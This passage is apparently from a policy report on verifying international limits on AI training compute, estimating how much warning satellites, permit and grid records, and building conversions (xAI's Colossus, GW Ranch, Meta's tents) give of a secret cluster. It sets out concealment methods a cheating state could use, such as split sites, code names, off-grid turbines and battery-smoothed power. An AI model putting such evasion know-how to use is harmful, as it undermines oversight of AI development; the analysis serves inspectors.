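Thermal images also come too late to warn of a new data center, because it gets hot only when its computers start running, and by then the detection window has closed. They could still expose a site that analysts overlooked during construction, but that would help mainly under the looser limits, which might take the cheater months to reach.

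### What it costs to hide

A builder could try to hide a data center from satellites by putting it underwater or underground, disguising it as something else, or splitting it into small pieces, but each method has drawbacks.

An underwater cluster would be very hard to see once it was running. Teague and colleagues consider one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and occupy 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. They calculate that a current of just 0.17 meters per second would dilute the heat enough to keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. HotSat-2 wouldn't help much, because its camera works in the wrong part of the infrared for measuring sea temperature accurately.

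Building and maintaining such a cluster on the seabed would be much more conspicuous. The builder would need shipyards that can make pressure vessels and a ship that can lay heavy power cables. Perhaps 20 to 30 such ships exist, and they normally carry transponders that outsiders can track. Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common repairs involve unplugging a component or cleaning a cable by hand, which is difficult at the bottom of the sea. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could keep such a cluster running with enough spare equipment, but only if it cared much more about secrecy than about money or time.

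They think an underground site is more practical because technicians can walk around in it. The builder could use an old mine, generate power off the grid, and pass off the construction as mining. The builder would still have to remove the heat and, if it dug a new cavity, dispose of the rock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that geophysical sensors could help detect the digging, but may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

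An ordinary-looking industrial building is probably cheaper than either. The equipment can arrive in normal shipments, and nobody is surprised to see workers going in and out. The main difficulty is hiding the cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a state could fairly easily hide the difference between cooling for AI chips and cooling for other computers, but Epoch AI expects designs without obvious outdoor cooling to become less viable as builders pack more power into each building. Both could be right, since a cheater could pay for much more floor space and spread the chips thinly across it.

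Splitting a cluster across many small sites is probably the most effective way to hide it from satellites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state that already had the chips could likely hide it. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips.

The drawback is that the sites have to train one model over slow connections. In normal training, groups of chips exchange their updates to the model after every step. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, that meant about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates about a hundred times less often and to compress each update about a hundredfold. If both savings work together, each group needs to send and receive only about 13 megabytes per second, which a good home internet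 connection can carry. This estimate is rough because the experiments behind the less frequent exchanges used models with at most 7 billion parameters, against Llama's 405 billion, and in one experiment the model came out slightly worse.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of the 20 had an independent 5 percent chance of being found, outsiders would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. They would then have proof of cheating, though up to 19 others might still be running.

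Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cheater would need only one site instead of 20. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would pass the limit in about six days, and it would fit in a building too ordinary to attract a satellite analyst's attention.

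## What do power and permit records add?

A data center disguised as a warehouse still needs electricity, so a power company may notice even a 6-megawatt cluster of 5,000 H100s, which satellite analysts could easily overlook. In the United States, large projects also need permits, and the first public record can appear almost a year before anyone clears the land. Outsiders learn much less from these records about who will use the building, and very little about small sites.

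### From the land deed to the substation

American data centers leave records in roughly the same order, though developers often take several steps at once. Most of the examples here come from Texas.

The developer first buys or leases land. County offices hold the deeds and surveys, as The Texas Tribune (2026) explains, so anyone can look up who owns a plot, though they may not recognize the name. *Ongoing Investigation*, from the small outlet Subtxt Press, reports that Meta does not appear under its own name in the Texas registry of data centers. The outlet links Meta to two registered companies, Winner LLC (doing business as Ernst LLC) and Wurldwide LLC (doing business as Statue LLC), but couldn't confirm where Wurldwide's site is.

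A zoning decision often comes next, usually at a public meeting. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so a developer who builds outside city limits there may skip this step. If the developer wants a tax break, the county still has to vote on it in public.

An *interconnection request* is an application to connect a large new load or generator to the grid. In most of Texas, these requests reach the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT (2026) defines a large user as a single site with peak demand above 75 megawatts. Under the schedule it published in June 2026, projects in the first batch had to submit their studies by July 10 and would learn in spring 2027 how much power they could have from 2028 to 2032. The requests therefore give at least a year and a half of warning before the power is available, but the public mostly can't read them.

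A developer who wants to generate power at the data center itself (*on-site generation*) needs an air permit for the turbines or engines. This may be the most useful public record, because the application gives the location and the number of machines. One example is GW Ranch, a gas plant of up to 7.65 gigawatts planned for Pecos County in West Texas. Documents linked in Cleanview's *Scoop* date the application to August 4, 2025, and the permit to January 21, 2026. Land clearing started in July 2026, according to Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon's campaign page *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, so anyone who read the application had about 11 months' notice.

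Permit records provide less advance notice of smaller plants. Texas has approved many gas projects of up to 500 megawatts within a month, according to an analyst quoted in *Country’s Largest Air Pollution Permit Issued to Power Plant for Data Centers* (Baddour). One 519-megawatt plant near San Antonio, with 206 generators, got its permit in 22 days. Some developers start work before they have a permit, as SpaceX did when it began installing turbines at its campus near Brownsville, according to satellite images described in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026).

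Building records tend to appear close to the start of work. Texas keeps a public register of construction projects so that officials can check them for disabled access. The entry for Amazon's first Pecos County building, for example, gives the address, owner, floor area, cost and planned dates (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page*, 2026).

| Record | Project and date | Timing |
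|---|---|---|
| First substation | Stargate Abilene, 2022 | 2 years before land clearing |
| Air permit application | GW Ranch, August 4, 2025 | 11 months before land clearing |
| Air permit | GW Ranch, January 21, 2026 | About 6 months before land clearing |
| Building registration | "Project Llano," January 26, 2026 | 11 weeks before the stated start |
| Building registration | "Project Eagle," August 5, 2026 | 4 weeks before the stated start |
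| Building registration | Amazon, Pecos County, August 4, 2026 | 3 days after the stated start |
| Building registration | Black Pearl, September 25, 2024 | 7 weeks after the stated start |
| Air permit | SpaceX, near Brownsville, November 2026 | After turbine installation began |

The stated dates may be unreliable. Amazon's Pecos County building has a floor area of 189,060 square feet, an estimated cost of $300 million and a planned construction time of four months. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation entry for Project Eagle lists the same area and cost, but a construction time of a year. The two construction times can't both be typical of the same building, and four months would be extremely fast.

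Other agencies hold records that few people think to check. A builder in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, included a survey for endangered species on 789 acres in its application for the federal permit it needed to start construction. The Environmental Protection Agency issued the permit after 14 days, effective October 2, 2025, according to El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center*. A search of the agency's database would have shown the site's size and the names of its builders.

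### How Cleanview found Amazon

The GW Ranch permit went to Pacifico Energy, an infrastructure company that planned to sell power to data centers. Outsiders knew for months that somebody might build a huge campus there, but they didn't know who.

In the first week of August 2026, Amazon filed construction records for three data center buildings. The record for the first building lists Amazon Data Services as the owner and gives an address on Highway 18, near Fort Stockton. According to the San Antonio Current, the air permit application for GW Ranch had described 8,400 acres along the same highway, about 17 miles north of the town. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects and data centers, found in satellite images that land clearing had begun at the place described in the air permit records. When Cleanview then asked Amazon, the company confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned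 to buy the plant's power. Cleanview published the story on August 7, three days after the date on the construction record.

Cleanview later wrote that making the link took only a few hours but relied on thousands of hours spent building its database. An inspectorate would have to do similar work in advance, since a single air permit means little until it can be compared with other records.

The case suggests that a specific suspicion can be confirmed quickly. However, the suspicion became specific only when Amazon's name appeared, after the clearing had begun. Confirmation also depended on Amazon filing under a recognizable name. If the owner had been an unknown company, Cleanview could still have matched the address, but it would have had nobody to ask.

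Project Eagle, in another part of Texas, shows how records can suggest who owns a code-named project. The same person filed the papers for it and for Amazon's Pecos County building, one day apart, and the two buildings have the same floor area. Amazon is therefore a reasonable guess as the owner, though other clients could use the same consultant and a similar design. A government that built several secret sites might repeat its designs and contractors too.

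### Secrecy by contract

Private companies already hide a lot without breaking any law. The Texas Tribune reports that many developers require local governments and residents to sign nondisclosure agreements. Developers also split their plans into several minor air permits, which attract less attention than one large permit. A former federal enforcement chief thought Stargate Abilene's expansion should have had a single permit. At GW Ranch, the power plant and the data centers are legally separate, so each set of permits covers only part of the project.

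Code names are also common. Officials in Hood County, Texas, had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026). McEntush, who works for a venture capital firm, points out that companies have an innocent reason to hide their names, since sellers charge more when they know the buyer is famous. But this common practice makes a secret project harder to detect, because an anonymous buyer with a confidentiality agreement looks like any other developer.

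The state can learn much more than the public. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers seeking grid connections and said that any project that didn't cooperate would be refused one, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit* reports that the audit asked for each project's ownership structure and controlling interests. By December 3, 95 percent of the projects had answered the audit, whereas only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey by June.

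ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish their individual answers. The developers of only six were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought developers were worried about revealing exact locations, so it decided to ask for the county instead of GPS coordinates, but disclosure remains optional.

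So a government that controls grid connections can collect detailed information on hundreds of sites within about four months. But the answers may be inaccurate, and under an agreement, that government might be the one cheating.

### 474 gigawatts of requests

*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reports that large users were seeking about 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid in June 2026, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. That is more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts. Requests had totaled 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

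Most of these data centers will never be built. Developers often submit the same project at several sites, and many have no customer. According to *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (Cobler, 2026), ERCOT says its demand forecasts are wrong because so many developers request connections prematurely. In late July, 315 of the 688 projects ERCOT had sorted lacked a qualifying study. Those 315 accounted for about 274 gigawatts.

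LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tally of ERCOT's reports, compares about 410 gigawatts of requests in March 2026 with 9 gigawatts approved to connect and 3.9 gigawatts observed operating, just under 1 percent of the amount requested. That share understates how much will eventually be built, because many developers want power only in later years. Even so, a single request is very weak evidence that anyone will build a data center, let alone a forbidden one, and an inspector who investigated every request would spend nearly all her time on sites where nothing has been built.

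Texas is trying to remove the least serious projects. Developers in the first batch must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. ERCOT also planned to check a sample of the projects for purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the buildings. Those documents would be far more useful to an inspector than the request itself. Under these rules, a government hiding one real gigawatt among ten false ones would have to post $500 million for the decoys and forge many contracts, although it could presumably exempt itself from the security requirement.

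An air permit is better evidence than a request, but it isn't proof of construction. Thomas, who founded Cleanview, counts 24 gigawatts of gas plants with permits to power Texas data centers, of which about 3 gigawatts, or one-eighth, are operating or under construction. The unbuilt plants include most of Project Matador, near Amarillo, where the developer Fermi America has approval for 90 turbines, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede from the power*. In April 2026, Fermi said on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction. Cleanview checked satellite images and found that no data center building had started to go up and that nothing changed from month to month.

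Permits can also understate a project's size. In Hubbard, Texas, a campus for Anthropic will depend entirely on its own gas plant. The developer agreed to provide 1.6 gigawatts and construction is well underway, but its only air permit covers about 490 megawatts, less than a third of that.

### The turbines in Memphis

xAI's Colossus cluster shows what images and records can do together. On March 31, 2025, a photographer flew over the Memphis site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group. The aerial pictures showed 35 gas turbines, while the permit papers covered 15.

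Accounts of the permits differ. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI received an offer of permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that its 35 turbines clearly violated it. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued at the time that xAI had no air permit for any of them. It said that xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department in January 2025 for 15 permanent turbines, and that the county treated the turbines already there as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. The law center's version is probably more accurate, because the county did not approve the 15 permanent turbines until July. The site did have 35 turbines when the paperwork listed 15, but that paperwork was an application, and whether the mismatch broke the law was in dispute.

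Memphis's mayor said that only 15 of the turbines were in use. The law center responded with thermal images showing that 33 were hot. xAI later removed some turbines, and by October 19, 2025, a satellite image showed 12.

It took both sources to find the discrepancy. The 35 turbines were visible from the air, but there was no reason to think that was too many without the records, which on their own would have suggested there were only 15. Arms inspectors would likewise need both a government's declaration and images to discover that a site declared at 50 megawatts had equipment for 150.

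The Federation also used Memphis to test whether an analyst could estimate the power supply. In July 2024, the local utility published a satellite image that labeled an existing 8-megawatt substation and a future 150-megawatt one. A third substation that appeared later looked about the same size as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's own figures. The estimate relied on the utility's label for a similar substation next door, and a secret builder would not publish such a label.

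The Memphis case is weaker evidence about warning time because Colossus was already running when the plane flew over. The pictures revealed an undeclared power supply but provided no advance warning of the cluster itself.

Records can also make a satellite search more efficient. Suppose again that an analyst has 21 suspicious building sites, each with a 4.5 percent chance of being the secret data center. If reliable records explain 90 percent of the false alarms, about two false alarms remain, and each remaining site's chance rises to about 32 percent. But the government may have registered the secret site as something else, such as a furniture warehouse, and the analyst would then cross it off. She should use records to clear a site only if somebody can check them.

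### What electricity data can show

A grid operator can observe a data center through requests for new connections, construction of new substations, and growth in local demand. The utility can also read the customer's meter, which measures the power the site actually uses.

The smallest load that would stand out depends mostly on where it is measured. Seventy-five megawatts is less than 0.1 percent of peak demand in Texas, and a 1 percent error in forecasting that peak is 910 megawatts, enough to conceal a dozen 75-megawatt sites. On a 150-megawatt substation, a 6-megawatt cluster adds 4 percent, which could be mistaken for a busy week at a factory. On the 8-megawatt substation in Memphis, the same cluster would take up three-quarters of the capacity, and the utility's engineers would certainly want an explanation.

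Growing demand for power makes the problem harder. According to E&E News' *Texas power demand could double with data center surge*, ERCOT's chief executive told lawmakers that demand could reach 175 gigawatts by 2032, with at least 65 gigawatts of the increase coming from large projects. Spread over six years, those 65 gigawatts would average about 30 megawatts a day. Ten years ago, a new 30-megawatt load would have stood out in a quiet county.

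Legal thresholds also affect which sites appear in these records. A site just under 75 megawatts would fall outside ERCOT's process for large users, yet at Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip it could run nearly 50,000 H100s, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that it was unclear whether even the governor's audit would cover projects below the threshold. A separate Texas rule on load forecasting starts at 10 megawatts, according to the unofficial Compute Law Blog. A 10-megawatt threshold would be much better for an AI agreement, though it would still miss a cluster of 5,000 chips.

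Such a low threshold would also catch many ordinary factories. The pattern of power use over hours or seconds may help distinguish them from data centers, especially when inspectors know what equipment is inside.

On-site generation removes much of this evidence. GW Ranch will start with no connection to the Texas grid, so ERCOT will have no meter there. Cleanview counts nearly 60 gas projects of this general kind announced in the United States since the start of 2025, with a combined 90 gigawatts. Other projects will combine a gas plant with a smaller grid connection. ERCOT lets these customers subtract their own generation from the grid capacity they need, so an analyst who saw only the connection would underestimate the site's power.

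However, a cheater who leaves the grid has to build a power plant, which is easy to see. Analysts can recognize gas turbines from above by their exhaust stacks and air inlets, and in Memphis the turbines were what attracted attention. At 35 percent efficiency, generating 75 megawatts also takes about 17 million cubic feet of gas a day, which requires a pipeline and a supplier who knows where the gas is going. I expect off-grid power to help a small site more than a large one, since a few megawatts of generators could belong to almost any factory.

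### Hidden bitcoin miners in China

Most countries don't publish searchable permit records, and a cheating government could leave its own project out of them. The best evidence on hidden electricity users under such conditions comes from cryptocurrency mining in China, which the government suppressed in 2021.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, uses the internet addresses of miners who connect to large mining pools to estimate where bitcoin mining happens. Its estimates put China's share of the world's mining at 46 percent in April 2021, zero in July and August, after the crackdown, and 22 percent in September.

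Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought many had probably kept running and hidden their location behind foreign proxy servers. If so, the reported figure of zero was wrong for two months. The 22 percent figure is also uncertain, because the data cover only some mining pools and proxies can distort the data in either direction.

If mining worldwide used around 10 gigawatts at the time, 22 percent of it was about 2 gigawatts, as much power as 300 clusters of 5,000 H100s would use. That was only about 0.2 percent of China's electricity use, so nobody could have found it in national statistics. In December 2021, CNBC interviewed a miner who had spread his machines across several sites so that none would stand out on the grid. He also took power directly from small local sources, such as dams, that weren't connected to the grid. Provincial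 officials who looked for mining traffic on the internet found some of it inside state-owned institutions.

The comparison with Bitcoin miners is imperfect. AI clusters may be easier to find because Bitcoin machines work independently, so a miner can split them among several sheds, which is much harder to do with chips that train one model. But AI clusters may also be harder to find. The miners were hiding from their own government, which could cut off their electricity and question the utility. Foreign inspectors could do neither, and the utility might be helping the cheater.

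### Treaty declarations and intelligence

An agreement could replace some of the missing records by requiring each government to hand over a list, with coordinates, of its large electricity connections, on-site generators and data centers. Texas has shown that a government can collect most of this quickly. Inspectors would compare the list with satellite images and visit places where the two did not match.

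Each declaration gives inspectors a claim they can try to disprove, which they don't have when a state publishes nothing. Declarations would work best against large new sites, because a government that listed a data center as a factory would have to explain the chillers. If the false entry is for a 6-megawatt site, however, inspectors may never find evidence against it.

Intelligence agencies might obtain the real records by recruiting someone at a utility or intercepting orders for transformers. They could then have warning before anyone cleared the land, as an American analyst can from an air permit. It is hard to estimate from public sources how often they would succeed. They might also hesitate to show their evidence to other governments for fear of exposing the source, which would delay confirmation of the suspicion.

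Electricity records help least when the building already uses a lot of power. A smelter or bitcoin mine with a 100-megawatt connection has had its substation and high bills for years. If the owner replaces the old equipment with AI chips, there may be no new request to find, and the meter reading may hardly change.

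## How much warning does converting an existing building give?

Converting an existing building can give outsiders as little as three months' warning. By comparison, the first building at Abilene, which was newly built, took 16 months from land clearing to running chips. The fastest well-documented conversions are by xAI, which turned two large buildings in Memphis into AI clusters. xAI was in an unusual hurry, but a government trying to break an agreement before anyone noticed would also be in a hurry.

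### What a conversion skips

A conversion skips the stages of construction that satellites show best. The building is already standing, so analysts never see bare earth, foundations or a steel frame.

The previous owner may also leave useful utility connections. xAI's first building was a Memphis factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. It came with 785,000 square feet, a cooling tower, heavy electrical feeds and air conditioning throughout, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), said in its *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024) that nearby there were a large gas main, a water main with twice the spare capacity xAI needed, and a substation that could supply 8 megawatts immediately. MLGW planned to raise that to 50 megawatts by August 1, 2024, for only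 $760,000, the television station WREG reported.

The builder still has to fit out the inside. A factory spreads its electricity over a wide floor, but AI chips need it concentrated in small cabinets called racks. Colossus has 64 H100s in a rack, and Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so each rack draws roughly 90 kilowatts, about as much as 80 American homes. Electricians have to run heavy cables to every row, plumbers have to pipe in liquid coolant, and technicians have to wire thousands of chips into one network.

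This indoor work isn't visible from above, but outsiders can see the chillers or cooling towers, any new substation or generators, and the trucks that bring them. Smaller sites may not show even these signs. The Federation of American Scientists warns that data centers below 50 to 100 megawatts can sit in existing buildings without the clear visual signatures of a large campus.

A conversion can also leave fewer public records. When the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024) asked the county health department for its records on the factory, a county attorney replied on August 1, 2024, that there were no construction or operating applications for the address. Gas turbines had been running there since June, and xAI didn't apply for a permit until the winter, according to E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. An analyst waiting for an air permit application would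 have missed the whole conversion.

### The 122 days

On September 2, 2024, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online that weekend and that "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (Fortune, 2024). Counting back from Sunday, September 1, gives a start date of May 2. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says the 122 days covered both the building and the computer, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

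Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to April 24, which is slightly too late for the start of the project. An official at the Greater Memphis Chamber told WREG that xAI was already looking for a building on March 3 and hoped then to be running by June 1. The project became public in June, which Fortune mistakenly gave as the month xAI chose Memphis.

The end date is more misleading. Musk had already announced on July 22 that training was under way, though Data Center Dynamics noted that outsiders did not know how much of the cluster was online. Datatechvibe's *xAI's Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 32,000 chips. Epoch AI's first estimate is later and lower, at 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11.

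The site also probably lacked the power to run all 100,000 chips at full power in early September. Epoch AI estimates that the computers alone needed 139 megawatts. MLGW's substation could supply 50 megawatts, and the law center estimated that the turbines could power 50,000 homes, or about 75 megawatts at Michigan Public's ratio of 150 megawatts to 100,000 homes. The total of about 125 megawatts would be too little even before cooling. These figures are rough, and xAI may have had turbines that the law center didn't count, but Musk's claim shows only that the chips were installed and connected.

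The table measures each event from July 22, the earliest reported date for the start of training. The date for the first racks is July 22 minus NVIDIA's 19 days. The date for the turbines comes from *Primary documents*, an online compilation, and is less certain, though Michigan Public also reports that they began appearing in June.

| Date | Event | Who could have noticed | Days from start of training |
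|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2024 | xAI is looking for a site | People in the talks | 141 before |
| April 24 | New road at the factory | Satellite analysts | 89 before |
| June 5 | Public announcement | Anyone | 47 before |
| June 12 | Turbines visible in a satellite image | Satellite analysts, neighbors | 40 before |
| About July 3 | First racks arrive | Workers, suppliers | 19 before |
| July 22 | Training begins, according to Musk | | 0 |
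| August 1 | Substation due to reach 50 megawatts | The utility | 10 after |
| September 2 | 100,000 chips in place | | 42 after |
| March 6, 2025 | Second substation almost connected | Satellite analysts | 227 after |

The detection window was about three months, or three and a half if Epoch AI's date of August 11 is right. A cheater with 32,000 H100s would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP less than a day after training began.

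Even three months overstates the warning, because a new road beside a factory is almost no evidence of a secret data center. The turbines were the first sign that would have made a sensible analyst suspicious, and they gave 40 days of warning. If she needed two weeks to get a clear image and her government needed a month to arrange an inspection, the inspectors would have arrived four days after training began.

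Cooling equipment must have arrived at about the same time. According to R&D World, xAI rented a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. If that is roughly true, the rental companies knew that someone needed an enormous amount of cooling, and an intelligence agency might learn more from them than from satellite images.

The new substations in Memphis gave no useful warning, unlike Abilene's first substation. xAI started with generators and the factory's old power connection, and the cluster already had 200,000 chips by the time its second substation was nearly ready.

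xAI also kept the project quiet for a surprisingly long time. Utility officials signed nondisclosure agreements, and city council members learned of the plan on June 5 or the night before. The chamber refused to say where the cluster would be, citing "global security concerns". That part of the secret didn't last, because reporters were already naming the Electrolux site that day, as Local Memphis' *'True,' says Elon Musk* (2024) shows. Still, a private company with no power to classify anything hid its plans from the public for three months, and the public then had less than seven weeks before training began.

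### A second conversion in Memphis

xAI did much the same again with Colossus 2, whose first cluster was in a warehouse of a million square feet. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing beside the warehouse to February 28, 2025, and thinks the first cluster was running by about October 19. That is a window of nearly eight months, for 239 megawatts of IT power.

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026, gives its own figure of 91 days in the prospectus for its share sale, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* (Friedman, 2026). Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives July 20, and Musk posted a picture of installed racks that month. SpaceX may therefore have started counting when the racks went in, almost five months after the land clearing. Inspectors should ignore such counts unless the company says exactly what they cover.

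Satellite images showed the cooling equipment fairly well. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers on August 22, about two months before the chips were running, and calculated that the chillers could cool roughly 200 megawatts.

The power supply was harder to find. The same picture showed no substation or turbines, because xAI had put the turbines at a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi and run power lines to the warehouse. An analyst who looked only at the warehouse could have concluded that it had far too little electricity to be an AI data center.

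Ontiveros and colleagues say that xAI did in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, since their six months end when the chillers were in place, and the chips took another two months. By Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 2 took about half as long as the first building at Abilene, despite having more than twice the IT power. Smaller new builds are not much quicker. The prospectus gives two years as the industry benchmark for 100 megawatts on new land, builders quoted xAI 18 to 24 months for a new site, and Ajman should take about 26 months.

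One company did both conversions, and it was willing to pay for rented equipment and run turbines without permits. Most companies would be slower, but a government could probably match its speed.

### Cryptocurrency mines

A bitcoin mine already has a power connection, so converting one would not require the turbines and new substations that xAI needed in Memphis. Two of the most obvious signs of a conversion would therefore be missing.

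However, cryptocurrency mining buildings are often unsuitable for training AI models. Mining machines work independently and tolerate being switched off, so owners put them in cheap sheds or shipping containers and cool them with outside air. Chips that train a model need fast cables between them, a steady power supply and, for the newest types, liquid cooling. Owners may find it easier to build a new hall beside the old substation than to refit the sheds.

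If the sheds are usable, the work resembles xAI's conversions, and the detection window is probably four to eight months. If a new hall is needed, the window is closer to a year, since the fastest buildings at Abilene took 12 months from the start of vertical construction. Both figures are estimates based on the work involved, not on data from actual mine conversions.

The first sign of conversion might be part of the mine going cold. According to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026), SatVu says its thermal image of the Rockdale mine shows this kind of difference between sections. A mine that shut down one section, left it cold for months and then added chillers would deserve an inspection. But miners also switch off when electricity is expensive or bitcoin is cheap, so a cold section alone is weak evidence of conversion.

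A utility may be able to distinguish AI training from cryptocurrency mining once the chips are running. Mining uses power at a nearly constant rate, whereas Musk complained that training at Colossus caused sudden swings of 10 to 20 megawatts. An engineer would notice swings that large on a 100-megawatt connection. But this would come too late to give warning before the cluster starts running, and a careful cheater could smooth out the swings with batteries, as xAI did.

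### Empty halls

The quickest conversion is to fill a data hall that already has power and cooling. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the inside, installing racks and connecting the network. If the hall is otherwise ready, only the racks and network remain, and that work could take as little as 19 days, based on NVIDIA's figure. The detection window is therefore about three weeks for a complete hall and five months or more for a bare one.

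If the building lacks chillers, the warning period starts when they arrive. If it already has them, the only outdoor sign is trucks delivering racks, which satellites are unlikely to capture. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of Colossus 1 spanning more than two years. Even with one image a week, an analyst would see the building only two or three times in 19 days and could not tell the delivery trucks from any others.

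Inspectors would do better to keep a list of empty halls and visit them, because the outside of a building can reveal very little. North Korea, for example, put its enrichment hall at Yongbyon inside an existing building.

### Newer chips on the same power

An owner can also add computing power without drawing more electricity by replacing old chips with better ones. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power before its 2025 upgrade, and the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 1,160. At those ratios, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could go from 72,000 to 116,000 H100-equivalents, an increase of more than 60 percent.

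If an agreement capped megawatts and nobody counted chips, the owner could convert the building without breaking the cap. If it capped computing power instead, inspectors who watched only the electricity meter would miss the violation.

Converting an existing building probably gives a few weeks of warning for each hall, starting when trucks take the old racks away. Metered power use would fall while the chips were out, but the owner could hide the drop by replacing one row at a time. The best warning would come earlier, from *chip accounting*, a checked record of where AI chips are and who holds them, because the owner has to obtain the new chips before installing them.

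Sometimes the new chips need different cooling, which is much easier to see. At Colossus 1, Epoch AI watched large cooling towers replace the air-cooled chillers between September 2025 and February 2026. A change like this would at least give inspectors a reason to ask what was happening inside.

### Tents in New Albany

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, is an example of extending an already well-known site. Cleanview describes three generations of buildings there. Meta opened five ordinary data centers between 2020 and 2023, then began building halls designed for AI, and more recently added tents on the south side of the campus, with gas turbines that aren't connected to the grid.

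Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 490,000 H100-equivalents on February 27, 2026, and 760,000 on May 28. By that estimate, Meta added 270,000 in three months, nearly three times what xAI had installed in Memphis by September 2024. Some of the added capacity was probably in the permanent halls rather than the tents.

A tent saves time on the shell but needs the same equipment inside. Meta once put up tents in eight weeks, and adding 150 days for indoor work gives about seven months of warning, starting when the ground is cleared. Turbines are a better sign because they are harder to explain away, but they might arrive only a few months before the chips start running.

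Analysts would notice an extension quickly because they already watch the campus, but they would find it harder to tell what it means because large campuses rarely stop building. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, saw signs of continuing construction at Colossus more than a year after it opened. If the campus is a declared site, inspectors can ask to see a new tent. If they have no right of entry, a forbidden tent would be fairly hard to identify among several permitted ones.

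### How much capacity could a cheater convert?

Large buildings with enough power are scarce. The chamber official called the Electrolux factory "one of the most sought-after buildings in the country" and said that no other American city had been able to meet xAI's schedule. The deciding factor was MLGW's ability to supply electricity. Yet the factory's existing connection could provide only 8 of the 150 megawatts xAI wanted, so xAI needed the turbines.

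Empty data halls are scarce too. Friedman describes vacancy rates as historically low, because AI companies are renting all the space they can find. A government could free up space by evicting tenants, but doing so would alert them.

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the largest stock of sites that could be converted. If the 137 American mines in the government's count average 75 megawatts, which is a guess, they have about 10 gigawatts in total, enough for nearly 7 million H100s at Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Only a fraction of that would be available, because most of the mines are already in use and many would need new halls. China's hidden miners had something like 2 gigawatts in 2021, enough for 1.3 million H100s, but they had spread it across many small sites.

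How much the scarcity of suitable buildings helps inspectors depends on the compute limit. To pass 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a cheater needs about 80,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, which draw roughly 120 megawatts. Few empty buildings have that much power, and adding it would probably require the turbines or substations that analysts look for. A country might have only a few dozen plausible sites, and inspectors could then watch them all.

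Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 80 chips and 120 kilowatts, which almost any factory could supply. The Electrolux plant's original 8 megawatts would have run about 5,300 H100s, enough to exceed the limit in under six days. If xAI had used only that power, it would have needed no turbines or new substation, and the cooling tower was already in place.

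## How much warning is there when a running data center changes its work?

Outsiders get almost no warning when a running data center switches to forbidden work, because only the software changes. Governments would get more warning if an agreement required data centers to shut down, or if it let inspectors inside.

### What the operator has to do

Many AI chips *serve* models, which means they run finished models to answer customers' requests. To move some of these chips to secret training, the operator first redirects their requests to the remaining chips. Engineers then load the training software and group the chips so that they can exchange updates over the fast internal network.

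Next they copy in the training data. A dataset of 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) at four bytes each would be 80 terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in under two hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes links of this size as typical at the edge of a data center.

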